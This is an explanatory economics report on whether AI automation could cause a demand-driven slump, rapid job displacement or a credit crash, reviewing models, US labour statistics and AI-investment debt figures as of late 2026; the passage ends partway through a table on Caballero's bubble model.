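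In Fornaro and Wolf's model, AI pushes inflation both up and down, and the size of the productivity gain determines which effect is larger. AI that replaces many workers but is only slightly more productive than them raises prices, while AI that greatly increases output would be more likely to lower them. The first result contradicts the common view that AI lowers inflation by making production cheaper, which Fornaro and Wolf attribute to Kevin Warsh, then a contender to chair the Federal Reserve. In the simulation, inflation drops slightly below target once firms have built enough machines.

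Automation may eventually require very low interest rates to maintain full employment. At first, firms borrow heavily to build machines, which raises the interest rate consistent with full employment. After the building boom ends, workers' lower share of income leaves consumption weak, and that rate falls below where it began. If it falls below the lowest rate the central bank can set, the economy gets stuck with unemployment and low investment.

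This trap is rather easy to fall into in the simulation because the real return on bonds starts at only about 0.5% and the central bank can't push the real rate below zero. An actual central bank can push it lower when there is inflation. With 2% inflation, for example, an interest rate of zero means a real rate of −2%. The danger is greatest for countries that already had low interest rates and low inflation before automation sped up.

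Fornaro and Wolf suggest that governments subsidise employment or cut taxes on labour. A subsidy makes workers cheaper to employ, which helps hold down prices during the early inflation. It also gives workers more to spend, which helps later, when there is too little spending. In the model, owners of capital pay for the subsidy through a tax that doesn't depend on their decisions.

A subsidy can also do harm at the wrong time. When everyone already has a job, the extra consumption forces the central bank to raise interest rates, so firms invest less in the machines that would raise output. In a slump, the extra sales encourage investment. The subsidy also has to be small enough that firms don't undo the automation, whereas Falk and Tsoukalas's tax is meant to change how much firms automate.

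### What if owners already have all they want?

Imas considers a much larger change than a three-point shift in income. He imagines an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. When machines take over fishing, the workers move to the coconut groves, and cheaper fish may even leave them better off. When machines take over the groves too, the workers earn nothing. Each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day, so the island produces 200 items a day, although its machines could produce 10,000.

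The slump on the island depends on the owners being very unwilling to help the workers. Most of their machines are idle, so they could feed the workers without giving up anything they want. A government could end the slump by taxing output that the owners would otherwise not bother to produce. The parable shows that production can collapse when income depends on jobs that no longer exist, but it doesn't show that the collapse would be hard to fix.

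The formal version has the equation

output = baseline spending ÷ (1 − average share of extra income that people spend)

Baseline spending is what people would buy regardless of their current income. Before AI, it is 38. Workers receive 60% of income and spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, while owners spend 20 cents, so the average is 62 cents and output is 38 ÷ (1 − 0.62), or 100. AI then cuts workers' share of income to 5% and prices by 30%. Cheaper goods raise baseline spending only to 40, because people already have most of what they want. Average spending from each extra dollar falls to 23.5 cents, and output drops to 40 ÷ (1 − 0.235), or about 52.

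The response to lower prices matters enormously here. With the same spending habits, the equation gives these thresholds:

| Baseline spending after prices fall | Output falls if the labour share is below |
|---|---|
| 38 (no increase) | 60% |
| 40 | 57% |
| 57 | 33% |
| 76 | 6% |
| 80 or more | never |

Imas thinks output would probably not fall, partly because labour's share of income would have to collapse for that to happen. But a collapse is necessary only if people buy a lot more when goods get cheaper. With his own figure of 40, a drop in labour's share from 60% to 56% would be enough to make output fall.

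His better argument is that people keep finding new things to want. The real price of artificial light has fallen by a factor of 40,000 since 1800, and nobody wants 40,000 times as much light. But people now spend money on air conditioning and video games, which earlier generations didn't know to want. Rich owners might pay for life extension, for example, which would give firms a reason to invest in it.

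The equation also leaves out investment, so anything owners save disappears from spending. When Imas adds investment, it starts at 15% of output and would have to exceed 50% to keep output at 100. If interest rates can't fall far enough to encourage that much investment, output drops to about 37. He argues that cheaper credit wouldn't help because workers have no income to spend. That seems too strong as long as rates can still fall. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, firms respond to lower rates by investing more, and the investment boom eventually raises workers' incomes too.

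Imas also expects the change to be gradual and governments to respond before growth could turn negative, perhaps with shorter working weeks or more social insurance. He thinks automation could still slow growth. He favours a public investment fund that would pay everyone a dividend from shares they can't sell.

### Could automation leave too little saving?

Automation can also shrink an economy with full employment. Benzell and co-authors model this in *Robots Are Us* (2015), which Imas explains in some detail. In their model, people work when young and live on their savings when old. Some workers write computer code, which helps produce ordinary goods, and the others provide personal services that machines can't.

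Suppose technology improves so that code lasts longer. Programmers are in demand at first because their work keeps its value. Wages rise, people save more, and the economy grows. But old code accumulates and competes with new programmers. For example, once a chess program beats every human, nobody needs to pay for a better one. Programmers move into personal services and drive down wages there. Young people then earn less, so they save less. Their savings pay for machines and buildings, so the capital stock shrinks.

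In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8% and then falls to 4.2% below where it started. Wages end up 25% lower and the capital stock 65% lower. The generation alive during the boom gains, and later generations lose.

In this slump, the economy produces all that it can, but it has less equipment to produce with. Because the problem isn't weak demand, lower interest rates or a burst of government spending wouldn't fix it, and higher consumption could leave even less for investment. The remedy is more saving. When people in the simulation save much more of their wages, longer-lasting code makes them permanently better off.

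Whether automation would cause too much or too little saving depends on who receives the profits. In *Robots Are Us*, the owners of capital are old people who spend it before they die. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, they are rich households who keep accumulating. In the United States, the richest 10% own most of the capital, and Fornaro and Wolf cite evidence that the very rich save a lot, so a shortage of spending seems the more plausible danger there. The decline in *Robots Are Us* is also slow enough to give governments time to build up public savings, since each period of the model lasts 30–40 years.

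The newer model in Bayraktar's *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) also has flexible prices and no shortage of demand. Automation lowers consumption and the capital stock in one scenario and raises both in another. The first scenario assumes that AI makes it harder for workers to move into skilled jobs and that few households own the gains. It also assumes that AI makes existing equipment obsolete so quickly that depreciation rises from 6% to about 18% a year.

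Bayraktar describes the bad scenario as a stress test rather than a central estimate. If AI instead helps workers acquire skills, consumption and capital are substantially higher at the same level of automation. A rough comparison with American data puts the United States close to the boundary between the two scenarios.

### What a lasting slump would require

A short slump could happen simply because layoffs outpaced the response of central banks and governments. For output to stay below its potential for years, all of these conditions would have to hold together:

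- Labour's share of income falls, and displaced workers don't soon find other work at similar pay. The fall needn't be huge: in Fornaro and Wolf's model, three percentage points are enough if policy doesn't respond.
- The people who receive the income instead, including shareholders and AI suppliers, spend much less of it, or spend it abroad.
- Lower prices don't lead households to buy enough extra goods, perhaps because they already have what they want or because their debts stay fixed while their pay falls.
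- Investment and exports don't rise enough to fill the gap. A boom in AI construction could prevent a slump for as long as it lasted, so the greater risk comes when the building slows down.
- The central bank can't cut real interest rates far enough, or won't because inflation is too high.
- Governments don't replace the missing spending. This seems the least likely to last for years in a country that can borrow in its own currency.

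## Could jobs disappear faster than the economy can adjust?

American employers hired more than five million people in June 2026, equal to 3.4% of their workforce, a rate American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish* describes as low. With so much turnover, an economy can absorb large layoffs as long as hiring doesn't fall much. Layoffs could cause a sudden collapse only if they came much faster than people found new work, and before central banks and governments could respond.

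A standard formula from labour economics gives an idea of how fast that is:

unemployment rate = rate of job loss ÷ (rate of job loss + rate of job finding)

Wang and Wong (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment*, put an unemployed American's chance of finding work at 28% a month in normal times. With unemployment at 5%, that implies about 21 job losses a year for every 100 workers. If that chance stayed the same, AI would have to cause about 23 more job losses per 100 workers every year to raise unemployment to 10%. But unemployment would also reach 10% with no extra layoffs if the monthly chance of finding work fell to 14%. How far unemployment rises therefore depends heavily on whether AI also takes the jobs that displaced workers would move to.

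### How fast jobs have disappeared before

Between January 2008 and February 2010, American employers cut about 8.7 million jobs, or 6% of the total. Unemployment rose from 5% to 10% in less than two years. Job losses came much faster in the pandemic, when about 22 million jobs disappeared in March and April 2020. More than half came back by the end of the year because many employers had closed only temporarily.

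Competition from Chinese imports destroyed jobs far more slowly. The economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and their co-authors estimated that it eliminated 2–2.4 million US jobs between 1999 and 2011, less than 0.2% of all jobs a year. The losses hit towns that made goods like furniture and textiles especially hard, and the worst-hit areas still had lower employment in 2019. Workers there moved and retrained far less readily than most economists had expected.

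Even slow job losses can do lasting local damage, though they don't cause a national slump. For AI to cause a sudden national collapse, jobs would probably have to disappear at something like the 2008 rate, about 3% a year, and not come back. Today that would mean losing nearly five million jobs a year.

### Why AI could spread quickly

A factory has to buy and install robots to automate, but companies can use AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, on computers they already own. An insurer that gets one agent to process claims reliably can run a thousand copies if it can pay for the computing. When a developer improves its model, every customer can use the better version the same day.

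AI may also take over the jobs that displaced workers would normally move into. Farm workers replaced by machines could move to factories because farm machines couldn't do factory work. A customer service agent who retrains as a bookkeeper may find that AI can do bookkeeping by the time she qualifies. Citrini Research's crash scenario relies on this effect, which would do more damage than the layoffs themselves because it lowers the chance of finding new work.

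This argument is strongest for office jobs. AI that can do accounts can't yet fix a boiler or lift a patient, so jobs like plumbing and nursing would remain for some time. But a laid-off accountant can't become a nurse in a few months, and employers may not want several million extra plumbers at current wages.

### Why firms may adopt it slowly

In *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis*, Citadel Securities strategist Flight (2026) thinks people confuse how fast AI improves with how fast companies use it. He writes that "recursive capability does not imply recursive adoption". Adoption of a new technology usually follows an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up as costs fall, and levelling off once the remaining users have less to gain. Companies also have to reorganise their work, satisfy regulators and decide who is liable for mistakes. An insurer is still responsible if an AI agent wrongly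 rejects a claim, so it may keep people to check the agent's decisions.

Even companies with firm plans to automate can take years to cut jobs. The consumer goods maker Procter & Gamble intends to cut its supply chain staff by 20–30% through automation by 2030.

The S-curve is weaker evidence than it looks because it doesn't show how steep the middle will be. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) cites surveys in which employed American adults spent between 4.1% and 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI from late 2024 to mid-2026. If the share rose from 4.1% to 6.3% over those 18 months and kept rising by the same number of points each year, it would reach half of all working hours in about 30 years. If it instead kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would take about seven years. Such surveys also miss any work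 that AI does without an employee.

AI spending is extremely uneven across firms. *Elastic Expectations* (Flight, 2026) uses transaction data from more than 70,000 firms to track monthly AI spending per employee. Between October 2023 and July 2026, that spending rose by $6,542 among the top 1% of firms and by $9.63 at the median firm. The average private-sector employee earns about $5,700 a month, so the heaviest users now spend more on AI per employee than that worker earns. The increase at the median firm would pay for about 15 minutes of the same worker's time. Some of the heaviest users may be AI companies themselves, since the data include rented computing. Still, most firms have barely started using AI, so the fastest growth in spending could lie ahead.

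### Computing costs as a brake

Flight's most original argument is that automation would raise its own price. Replacing office workers on a large scale would take far more computing than companies use now. If demand for computing grew faster than the supply of chips and electricity, its price would rise, and firms would stop replacing people once AI cost more than employing them.

*The Economics of Intelligence* (Flight, 2026) argues that the computing a task needs rises with the square of its complexity, because an AI agent has to keep reprocessing a growing record of instructions and earlier steps. Long tasks therefore become disproportionately expensive. Suppose an hour-long task costs $2 in computing, a person costs $50 an hour, and complexity is the length of the task. A 10-hour task then costs $200 with AI and $500 with a person. At 25 hours both cost $1,250, and the person is cheaper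 for anything longer.

Uber's chief technology officer gave Flight a real example in April, when he said the company had already exceeded the AI budget he thought he would need. If the budget was for the calendar year, Uber was spending about 3.5 times as fast as planned.

Later data weaken the case that the cost of AI will strongly slow job losses. By mid-August, the average price of tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models read and write, had fallen by 40% since the end of June. In the example, that moves the break-even point from 25 hours to about 42. Rental prices for one common AI chip fell by 41% from their peak in May and then recovered only part of the loss. Companies responded to cheaper AI by buying much more of it. Among the top 1% of firms, spending per employee rose by 49% in July alone. Flight presents this as good news for AI investors, but cheaper AI also lowers the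 cost barrier to replacing workers.

Scarce computing protects jobs most where AI and people cost about the same. The price of Citrini's $200-a-month agent would have to rise 75-fold to save the product manager's job. The $200 estimate may be far too low for such demanding work. But developers can make long tasks cheaper, for example by having agents summarise their earlier steps. Companies are also adding computing capacity quickly, as the investment figures from the Federal Reserve (2026) show. Scarce computing therefore seems more likely to delay job losses than to prevent them. A delay of a few years would still help by giving workers and governments time to adjust.

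### A model in which 23% of employment disappears

Wang and Wong's paper, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond published as a working paper, contains one of the few formal estimates of speed. In their model, AI learns from people who use it at work, so it improves faster when more people have jobs. It also deteriorates at a constant rate as errors appear:

growth rate of AI capability = μH − δ

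Here H is the share of workers who have jobs, μ is how fast AI learns from them and δ is how fast it deteriorates. As AI becomes more capable, firms get more chances to replace workers. Employment falls, which slows the learning, until learning only just makes up for deterioration. AI then stops improving, and employment settles at

H = δ/μ = 0.462/0.632 = 73%

Employment falls from 95% to 73% of workers, a loss of 23% of the original jobs. About half of the loss comes in the first five years, when employment drops by 11.5 percentage points. During those years, jobs disappear at about 2.4% a year, a little slower than in 2008–10 but for more than twice as long.

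Output per worker rises by 49% in those five years and eventually by 366%, which is described in the abstract as a threefold gain. Even with one job in eight gone, total output would grow by about 31% in five years, so GDP would show a boom. The model assumes that firms can sell everything they produce, so it leaves out any slump in demand that the layoffs might cause.

The size of the loss depends almost entirely on two numbers, δ and μ, neither of which measures how quickly AI learns a job. For δ, Wang and Wong assume that AI loses half its capability every 18 months, a figure they take from Moore's law, which describes how quickly computer chips improve. For μ, they take a typical value of the machine learning setting that controls how much a model changes at each training step, and treat it as the amount AI learns per hour. They then multiply it by annual working hours and by an AI adoption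 rate of 30%, the middle of a 20–40% range from surveys.

Small changes to these assumptions have large effects. Wang and Wong report the results for different half-lives, and the results for different adoption rates come from putting them into the formula:

| Assumption | Long-run loss of employment |
|---|---|
| Original (18-month half-life, 30% adoption) | 23% |
| 17-month half-life | 18.5% |
| 19-month half-life | 27.1% |
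| 20% adoption | none, because AI deteriorates faster than it learns |
| 40% adoption | 42% |

The model also has an outcome with no job losses. If firms have much more bargaining power, or if replacing workers costs more, workers may keep their jobs in return for a smaller share of what they produce. AI then keeps learning from them, and output keeps growing. In some cases either outcome is possible, and which one occurs depends on what firms expect. Wang and Wong warn that no one could tell from current data which outcome the economy was heading for.

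The paper's checks against outside evidence aren't convincing. It compares the model's 7.08% growth in output per worker with a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI would add 7% to world GDP. But the forecast is for the total gain over a decade, while 7.08% is the model's annual growth rate, which would roughly double output per worker in ten years. The paper also cites layoffs of 5–15% of staff at companies such as Meta and Intel, which are similar to the model's five-year loss. But companies that make the news for large layoffs don't represent the whole economy. The paper is useful for showing how job losses could be both large and fast, but its 23% figure shouldn't be treated as a forecast.

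### Unemployment and layoffs in late 2026

The American job market shows no sign of a collapse so far. Unemployment was 4.0% in November, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Among people with a university degree, whose jobs AI should threaten most, it fell from 2.9% to 2.4%.

However, unemployment fell because the labour force shrank, not because more people had jobs. The labour force, which counts people who have a job or are looking for one, shrank by about a million over the year, while the number of people with jobs fell by 123,000. If the labour force had not shrunk, the same level of employment would have meant an unemployment rate of 4.6%. Payrolls fell by 6,000 in November, after average gains of 67,000 a month over the previous year.

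Analysts disagree about how to read the November jobs report. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, quotes one economist who called it "awesomely strong" because nearly everyone who wants a job has one. People who had given up on AI-exposed careers could leave the labour force, but there is little sign of that. Only 328,000 people said they weren't looking for work because they believed there were no jobs for them, and that number fell in November. The share of people in the labour force has barely changed since January.

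Layoff announcements look more alarming. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 75,321 planned job cuts in November, up 71% from October (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Employers blamed AI for 20,992 of them, more than 16 times as many as in October, according to the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN (*11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026). Most of the companies citing AI used to be in technology, but consumer goods makers and insurers now cite it too (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026).

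But one month's jump is weak evidence of a trend. Employers announced 41% fewer job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025. They blamed AI for 142,393 of those cuts, which is fewer than the number of people American employers hire on an average working day. Employers also have reasons to blame AI when the real cause is weak sales or earlier overhiring, and Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that labour market data don't support many of their claims.

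Job advertisements are evidence against fast displacement. Flight found in April that postings had risen since May 2025 by 18% for software and accounting jobs and 9% for customer service, although postings overall had fallen 4%. Some of the software engineers may be installing AI that will later replace other people, and not every advertisement leads to a hire. Even so, fast displacement should show up first in these occupations.

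### Young workers in exposed jobs

The clearest warning sign is among people just starting work. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP, which pays about one in six American workers. It sorts occupations by how much of the work AI could do or speed up, and compares how employment has changed in the most exposed occupations and in the rest since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

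By June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11% in the exposed jobs and grown by about 10% in the others. Their employment in exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace, compared with 15% a year earlier. More experienced workers show no comparable gap. The losses are concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them.

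Firms seem to have done this mainly by hiring fewer young people rather than firing them. An employer that only cuts hiring can shrink no faster than its workers leave, so this is slower than a wave of layoffs. It also attracts less attention, because layoff announcements don't include people who never get a first job.

It is uncertain whether AI caused the gap. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found that the gap persists when they leave out technology firms or allow for rising interest rates. But it shrinks when they account for education, and part of it began before people widely used generative AI. It is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. They describe their results as a pattern and don't claim to have measured AI's effect.

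Other studies have mixed results. Tucker, at the US Census Bureau, found a 12.4% relative decline for 22- to 24-year-olds in exposed industries and attributed up to a quarter of it to monetary policy. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, cites similar findings on young workers' hiring in the US and Britain. But in Denmark, the decline is no greater in workplaces that encourage staff to use AI, which is hard to explain if AI is the main cause. Meng and Chen point out that young workers in the same kinds of jobs fell behind around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, before generative AI existed.

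### How many lost jobs could the data hide?

Most studies that compare occupations more and less exposed to AI find no clear effect on employment as a whole. Meng and Chen calculate how large a loss these studies could have missed. Workers report that each hour they spend using AI saves roughly 0.36 hours. If employers cut jobs in proportion to the time saved, an occupation whose workers spent 10% of their time using AI would lose about 3.6% of its jobs.

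They then use a monthly government survey of households to repeat a comparison by the Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale. From early 2022 to early 2026, employment grew about 1.3% more in the exposed occupations than in the others, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% less to 8% more. At the pessimistic end, each hour of AI use would eliminate 0.39 hours of employment, slightly more than the 0.36 hours it saves. It's therefore possible that employers turned all of the saved time into job losses, although the central estimate shows no loss. In a second comparison, the pessimistic figure is 0.45 hours of employment eliminated, compared with 0.35 hours saved.

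The effect is smaller than this result suggests, because people still use AI for only a small part of their work. It saves them 1.4–2.2% of their working hours, so even if all of that time became job losses, at most about 3.6 million American jobs would disappear. The pessimistic estimate of 0.39 would raise this to nearly four million. Spread over more than three years, that would be less than half the pace of job losses in 2008–10. But the total would be about 18 times the number of job cuts that employers have blamed on AI since 2023, so counting layoffs could miss most of the damage if firms mainly stopped hiring.

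These limits depend on strong assumptions, including that an hour of AI use has the same effect in every occupation and that workers report their time savings accurately. Meng and Chen also chose some of their methods after seeing the results. They recommend that researchers who track employment also record how many hours people in each occupation spend using AI, because larger surveys alone wouldn't show whether the occupations that lose jobs are the ones that use it most.

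## Could the AI investment boom end in a financial crash?

Share prices can fall much faster than employers can lay people off. Companies and their lenders have committed trillions of dollars to AI, so a financial crash could do serious damage before AI has replaced many workers.

A crash could have two opposite causes. If AI earns less than investors expect, data centres and the loans that financed them will lose value. If AI works extremely well, the companies and workers it displaces may default on their debts, as they do in Citrini Research's scenario.

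### How much the AI boom has borrowed

Until late 2025, the big technology companies paid for data centres almost entirely out of their own profits, but they now borrow heavily. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reports Federal Reserve figures from November showing that borrowers had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October, about five times the total for 2023. This kind of borrowing made up 31% of new investment-grade bonds from non-financial companies, up from less than 6% in 2023.

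The Fed estimates that more than $1.1 trillion of this public debt is outstanding. Nobody has a reliable total for private credit, which is lending by investment funds and insurers outside the banks and the public bond market.

Seven companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, also have more than $3 trillion of commitments that don't appear as debt in their accounts. Over $1 trillion of this is for leases that haven't started. The rest is mostly contracts to pay for supplies whether or not the company uses them.

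The $3 trillion figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it is the most the companies could have to pay and it counts a dollar due in 15 years the same as a dollar due tomorrow. In *How to Read an AI Headline*, the advisory firm Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found from the companies' filings that guarantees of other firms' obligations make up only about 4% of the total, or roughly $120 billion. Most of the rest is for the companies' own leases and orders. But a company has to pay for a lease even if nobody wants the computing, so in a downturn a lease is a lot like debt.

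The borrowing is likely to continue for years. The finance professor Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the buildout will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, according to Brookings' *The $10 trillion question*. That averages 3.63% of US GDP a year, a larger share than the railway, highway or telecom booms took.

### If AI earns too little

Suppose a developer builds a $10 billion data centre with $1 billion of its own money, $2 billion of risky loans and $7 billion of safer loans that have first claim on any income. An AI company leases the building and then fails. New tenants will pay so little that the data centre is now worth only $7.5 billion. The developer loses its entire $1 billion, the lenders who made the risky loans lose three quarters of their money, and those who made the safer loans lose nothing.

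In the actual boom, the riskier loans belong to high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private credit funds. If they suffered large losses, their investors would want to withdraw money. The funds would have to sell other assets or refuse withdrawals, and would make fewer new loans. A manufacturer with no connection to AI might then be unable to replace a loan that was due, and would have to cut investment or staff.

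Uncertainty could spread the damage further. Fed governor Michael Barr warns that complex financing makes it "hard to know where risk resides", which can lead nervous investors to sell more. They may pull out of a sound fund because they can't tell whether it has lent to failing data centres.

Chip designers often invest in their customers and guarantee the resale value of the chips that secure those customers' loans, according to *美联储重磅报告*, an article by 樊 (2026) for the Chinese news outlet Yicai. If demand for AI fell, a designer that did both would lose sales and have to pay out on its guarantees at the same time as its investments lost value. Nvidia's largest guarantee, for a campus in Ohio, could cost it up to $105 billion if tenants failed to pay.

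Because most of the equipment comes from abroad, a halt in construction would probably reduce GDP less than a fall in share prices would.

### How lower share prices would reduce spending

Horan (2026) calculates in *Understanding the LLM Bubble* that seven companies closely tied to generative AI gained $16 trillion in value in three years. They now account for a third of the total value of all listed US companies.

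Most estimates find that people cut their yearly spending by 2–5 cents for each dollar of share wealth they lose. In October 2025, the economist Gita Gopinath estimated that a crash on the scale of the one in 2000 would cost American households more than $20 trillion. At 3 cents per dollar, they would spend about $600 billion less a year, or nearly 2% of GDP. Gopinath herself estimated that GDP growth would fall by about two percentage points, not counting any fall in investment. The IMF forecasts US growth of 2.3%, so that alone would leave almost no growth.

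The richest tenth of households own almost 90% of the shares that Americans hold. They could afford to keep spending after a crash, so it is uncertain how much spending would fall. But if they did cut back, many of the people who lost work would be waiters, builders and shop staff who owned few shares.

### Will AI be productive enough to pay for itself?

The economist Servaas Storm argues in *Russell's Teapot* (2026) that AI's productivity gains will be small, fade quickly and never justify the spending. AI replaces some tasks but creates others, because people have to supervise it and correct its errors. He cites a survey of 6,000 firms in which about 80% reported no measurable effect on employment or productivity over three years. In April, he expected OpenAI to run out of cash within about two years, and perhaps in 2026.

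Storm was too dismissive of what AI can do. He described as a publicity stunt Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos, a model that is very good at finding security flaws. The same month, Mythos became the first model to take over a small simulated company network that the UK AI Security Institute uses for testing. In December, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over its hardest network in every completed run, though the network had no active defenders.

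Lenders have remained interested in AI since April. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a case study of Anthropic published in August, concluded that a lack of financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth in computing.

However, a capable technology can still lose money for its investors. The investor Tunguz calculates that revenue would have to grow by 55% a year, from roughly $150 billion a year to $1.35 trillion in five years. Cloud computing revenue is growing by 37% a year at Amazon, 43% at Microsoft and 82% at Google. These figures include ordinary cloud services, so AI revenue could be growing faster. They show strong demand, but don't yet establish whether revenue will grow fast enough.

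A comparison with wages gives a similar answer. According to Meng and Chen's figures, AI saves Americans 1.4–2.2% of their working hours. Employers paid $15.8 trillion in wages and benefits in 2025, so that time is worth about $220–350 billion a year. The projected buildout costs almost $1.3 trillion a year. To save labour worth that much, AI would have to save about 8% of working hours, four to six times as many as now. If the time people spend using AI kept growing at its recent percentage rate, this would take about five or six years.

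This test is rough. It leaves out foreign customers, AI agents that work without an employee, and any value AI provides besides saving time. On the other hand, it assumes that AI companies could charge for the whole saving, which competition would probably prevent. Storm's claim that the gains will never be large enough looks too strong. But even if AI investment earns back its cost in six years, lenders who need their money back in three could lose it.

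### If AI works too well

Private credit funds have lent heavily to software companies. If customers can use AI to write their own software, some of those companies will default. Investors will then ask for their money back, as they would if data centres failed. The funds will have less to lend to other borrowers.

Fear of such defaults has already caused trouble. Storm reports that shares in the investment firms Apollo, Blackstone and KKR fell by more than 40% from their peaks, and Blue Owl's by two thirds. He thinks the fears about software are mistaken and that loans to data centres are the greater danger. In November, funds that lend to mid-sized companies were still limiting withdrawals, and more money was leaving them than coming in. The limits save funds from having to sell loans cheaply in a panic, but they don't make the loans safer.

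Displaced workers would be the next to miss payments. Late payments on car loans are already well above their long-run median. Mortgages look safer, because most homeowners could repay the loan by selling their home. Someone who owes $250,000 on a $400,000 house could still repay the loan after prices fell by 20%. Widespread mortgage losses would probably require both mass unemployment and a much larger fall in house prices.

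If AI companies also earned good profits, the damage would be limited. Data centres would be full, so their lenders would be repaid, and shareholders in AI companies would have more to spend. Layoffs would have to be very large and fast for AI to seriously harm the whole financial system this way.

But AI could be extremely useful and still unprofitable if competition pushed its price down. Storm expects a price war because Chinese companies offer similar models much more cheaply. Something like this happened around 2000, when many of the telecom companies that had laid internet cables went bankrupt even though internet use kept growing.

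Cheap AI could therefore ruin software companies while earning too little to pay for data centres. A fund that had lent to both would lose money on both loans, so spreading its lending between them wouldn't protect it. This is probably the worst case for private credit.

### What happened in 2000 and 2008

The last two big American crashes had very different effects on output, although share prices fell by about half in each.

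| | Crash of 2000–02 | Crash of 2007–09 |
|---|---|---|
| What lost value first | Internet and telecom shares | Homes and mortgage debt |
| Fall in the S&P 500 | 49% | 57% |
| Who held most of the losses | Shareholders, including pension savers, and telecom bondholders | Homeowners, shareholders, and banks with little capital |
| Fall in real GDP | Less than 0.5% | About 4% |
| Highest unemployment rate | 6.3% | 10% |

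The 2001 recession lasted from March to November, and the next one from December 2007 to June 2009, according to the Federal Reserve's *Leverage in the Financial Sector*.

Debt explains much of the difference. Someone who owns $100 of shares outright can lose $50 and still owe nothing. The investment bank Lehman Brothers had about $30 of assets for every dollar of its own money, so a fall of just over 3% in their value was enough to wipe it out. In 2008, banks stopped trusting each other and cut lending, including to borrowers who had nothing to do with housing. Many homeowners owed more than their homes were worth and cut their spending sharply.

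The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (May 2026) describes the same two dangers in general terms. Households and businesses with a lot of debt may have to cut back on spending when their income or assets shrink, and financial firms with a lot of debt may be unable to absorb losses.

Most losses from an AI crash would fall on shareholders, as in 2000. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology firms, data centre developers, private credit and utilities. A 10% loss on that exposure, about $100 billion, would be well under half of what American banks earned in 2024. Banks also have near-record capital, and household debt is low compared with GDP.

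The weak points are hedge funds, which have borrowed more relative to their own money than at any time since the data began in 2013, and large life insurers, which also have a lot of debt. In a Fed survey of 23 people at financial and advisory firms, 87% named AI as a major risk to the financial system, up from 50% in May. These figures show how many respondents were worried, but they don't estimate how likely a crash is.

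An AI crash could easily cause a deeper recession than the one in 2001, because Americans have far more wealth in shares now and the AI boom involves a lot of debt. But a repeat of 2008 would probably require large hidden losses at banks or insurers, and so far there is little evidence of these.

### Could inflation prevent a rescue?

The Fed helped keep the 2001 recession mild by cutting its main interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% that year. It may find it harder to do the same next time. In a May 2026 article for Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed economist Simone Lenzu wrote that AI affects the economy through inflation, long-run capacity and financial stability. The analysis is Lenzu's own and not the Fed's official view.

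AI could raise prices before it lowers them. Companies have to reorganise their work and pay for new systems, so their costs may rise before their productivity does. Data centres also compete for electricity and memory chips, which has already made some consumer electronics more expensive. People who expect AI to make them richer may also spend more before the extra output exists.

AI's effect on long-run capacity is harder to measure. AI might raise output once and then leave growth as it was, or it might speed up growth permanently. Either would push up the interest rate that keeps the economy stable, but only permanently faster growth would keep that rate high. When output rises, a central bank can't easily tell whether the economy is overheating or can now produce more. Lenzu warns that the data can look the same in both cases for years.

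This leaves the central bank with a difficult choice. If it raises interest rates to control inflation, it could bring down share prices and make data-centre debt harder to repay before AI has delivered much. If it keeps rates low to protect the markets, inflation and borrowing could both rise. Insurers, pension funds and asset managers own several kinds of AI debt, so one change in expectations could cause them losses on several holdings at once.

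The conflict is probably worst before a crash. Once companies stopped building data centres, demand for chips and electricity would fall, and so would some of the pressure on prices. The Fed could then cut rates more freely, unless inflation had another cause, such as expensive oil.

Lenzu also draws a lesson from the 1990s. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Fed, correctly judged that computers were making the economy more productive and resisted calls to raise rates early, but a crash still followed.

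### When a boom leaves something behind

*Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) uses a formal model to show how investors can overpay for AI companies and still leave the economy permanently better off. Whether this happens depends on how much companies build before prices fall.

Normally, each extra machine earns less than the one before, so companies eventually stop adding more. In Caballero's model, AI does the work of people, so adding machines in effect also adds workers, and the return on capital stays steady for a while. More income goes to owners of capital, who save a larger share as they get richer and become willing to accept lower returns. The economy can therefore settle at either a low or a high level of capital.

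A threshold separates the low and high levels of capital. If investors judge returns correctly, capital below the threshold returns to the low level. An economy that starts there never reaches the high level, because capital doesn't earn enough at prevailing interest rates. Overoptimistic investors can push the economy past the threshold by bidding up the price of capital, which makes it profitable to build more.

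Investors gradually learn that returns are lower than they hoped:

mistaken extra return = starting mistake ÷ (1 + learning speed × years)

The more capital the economy already has, the less optimism the boom needs to continue. Suppose investors' expectations start four percentage points too high, and capital starts at 100 and grows by 10 a year while the boom lasts. At first, the boom continues only if expectations are at least two points too high. This threshold falls steadily to zero as capital rises to 200.

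| Year | Capital if the boom continues | Extra return investors must expect | Slow learners expect | Fast learners expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 120 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
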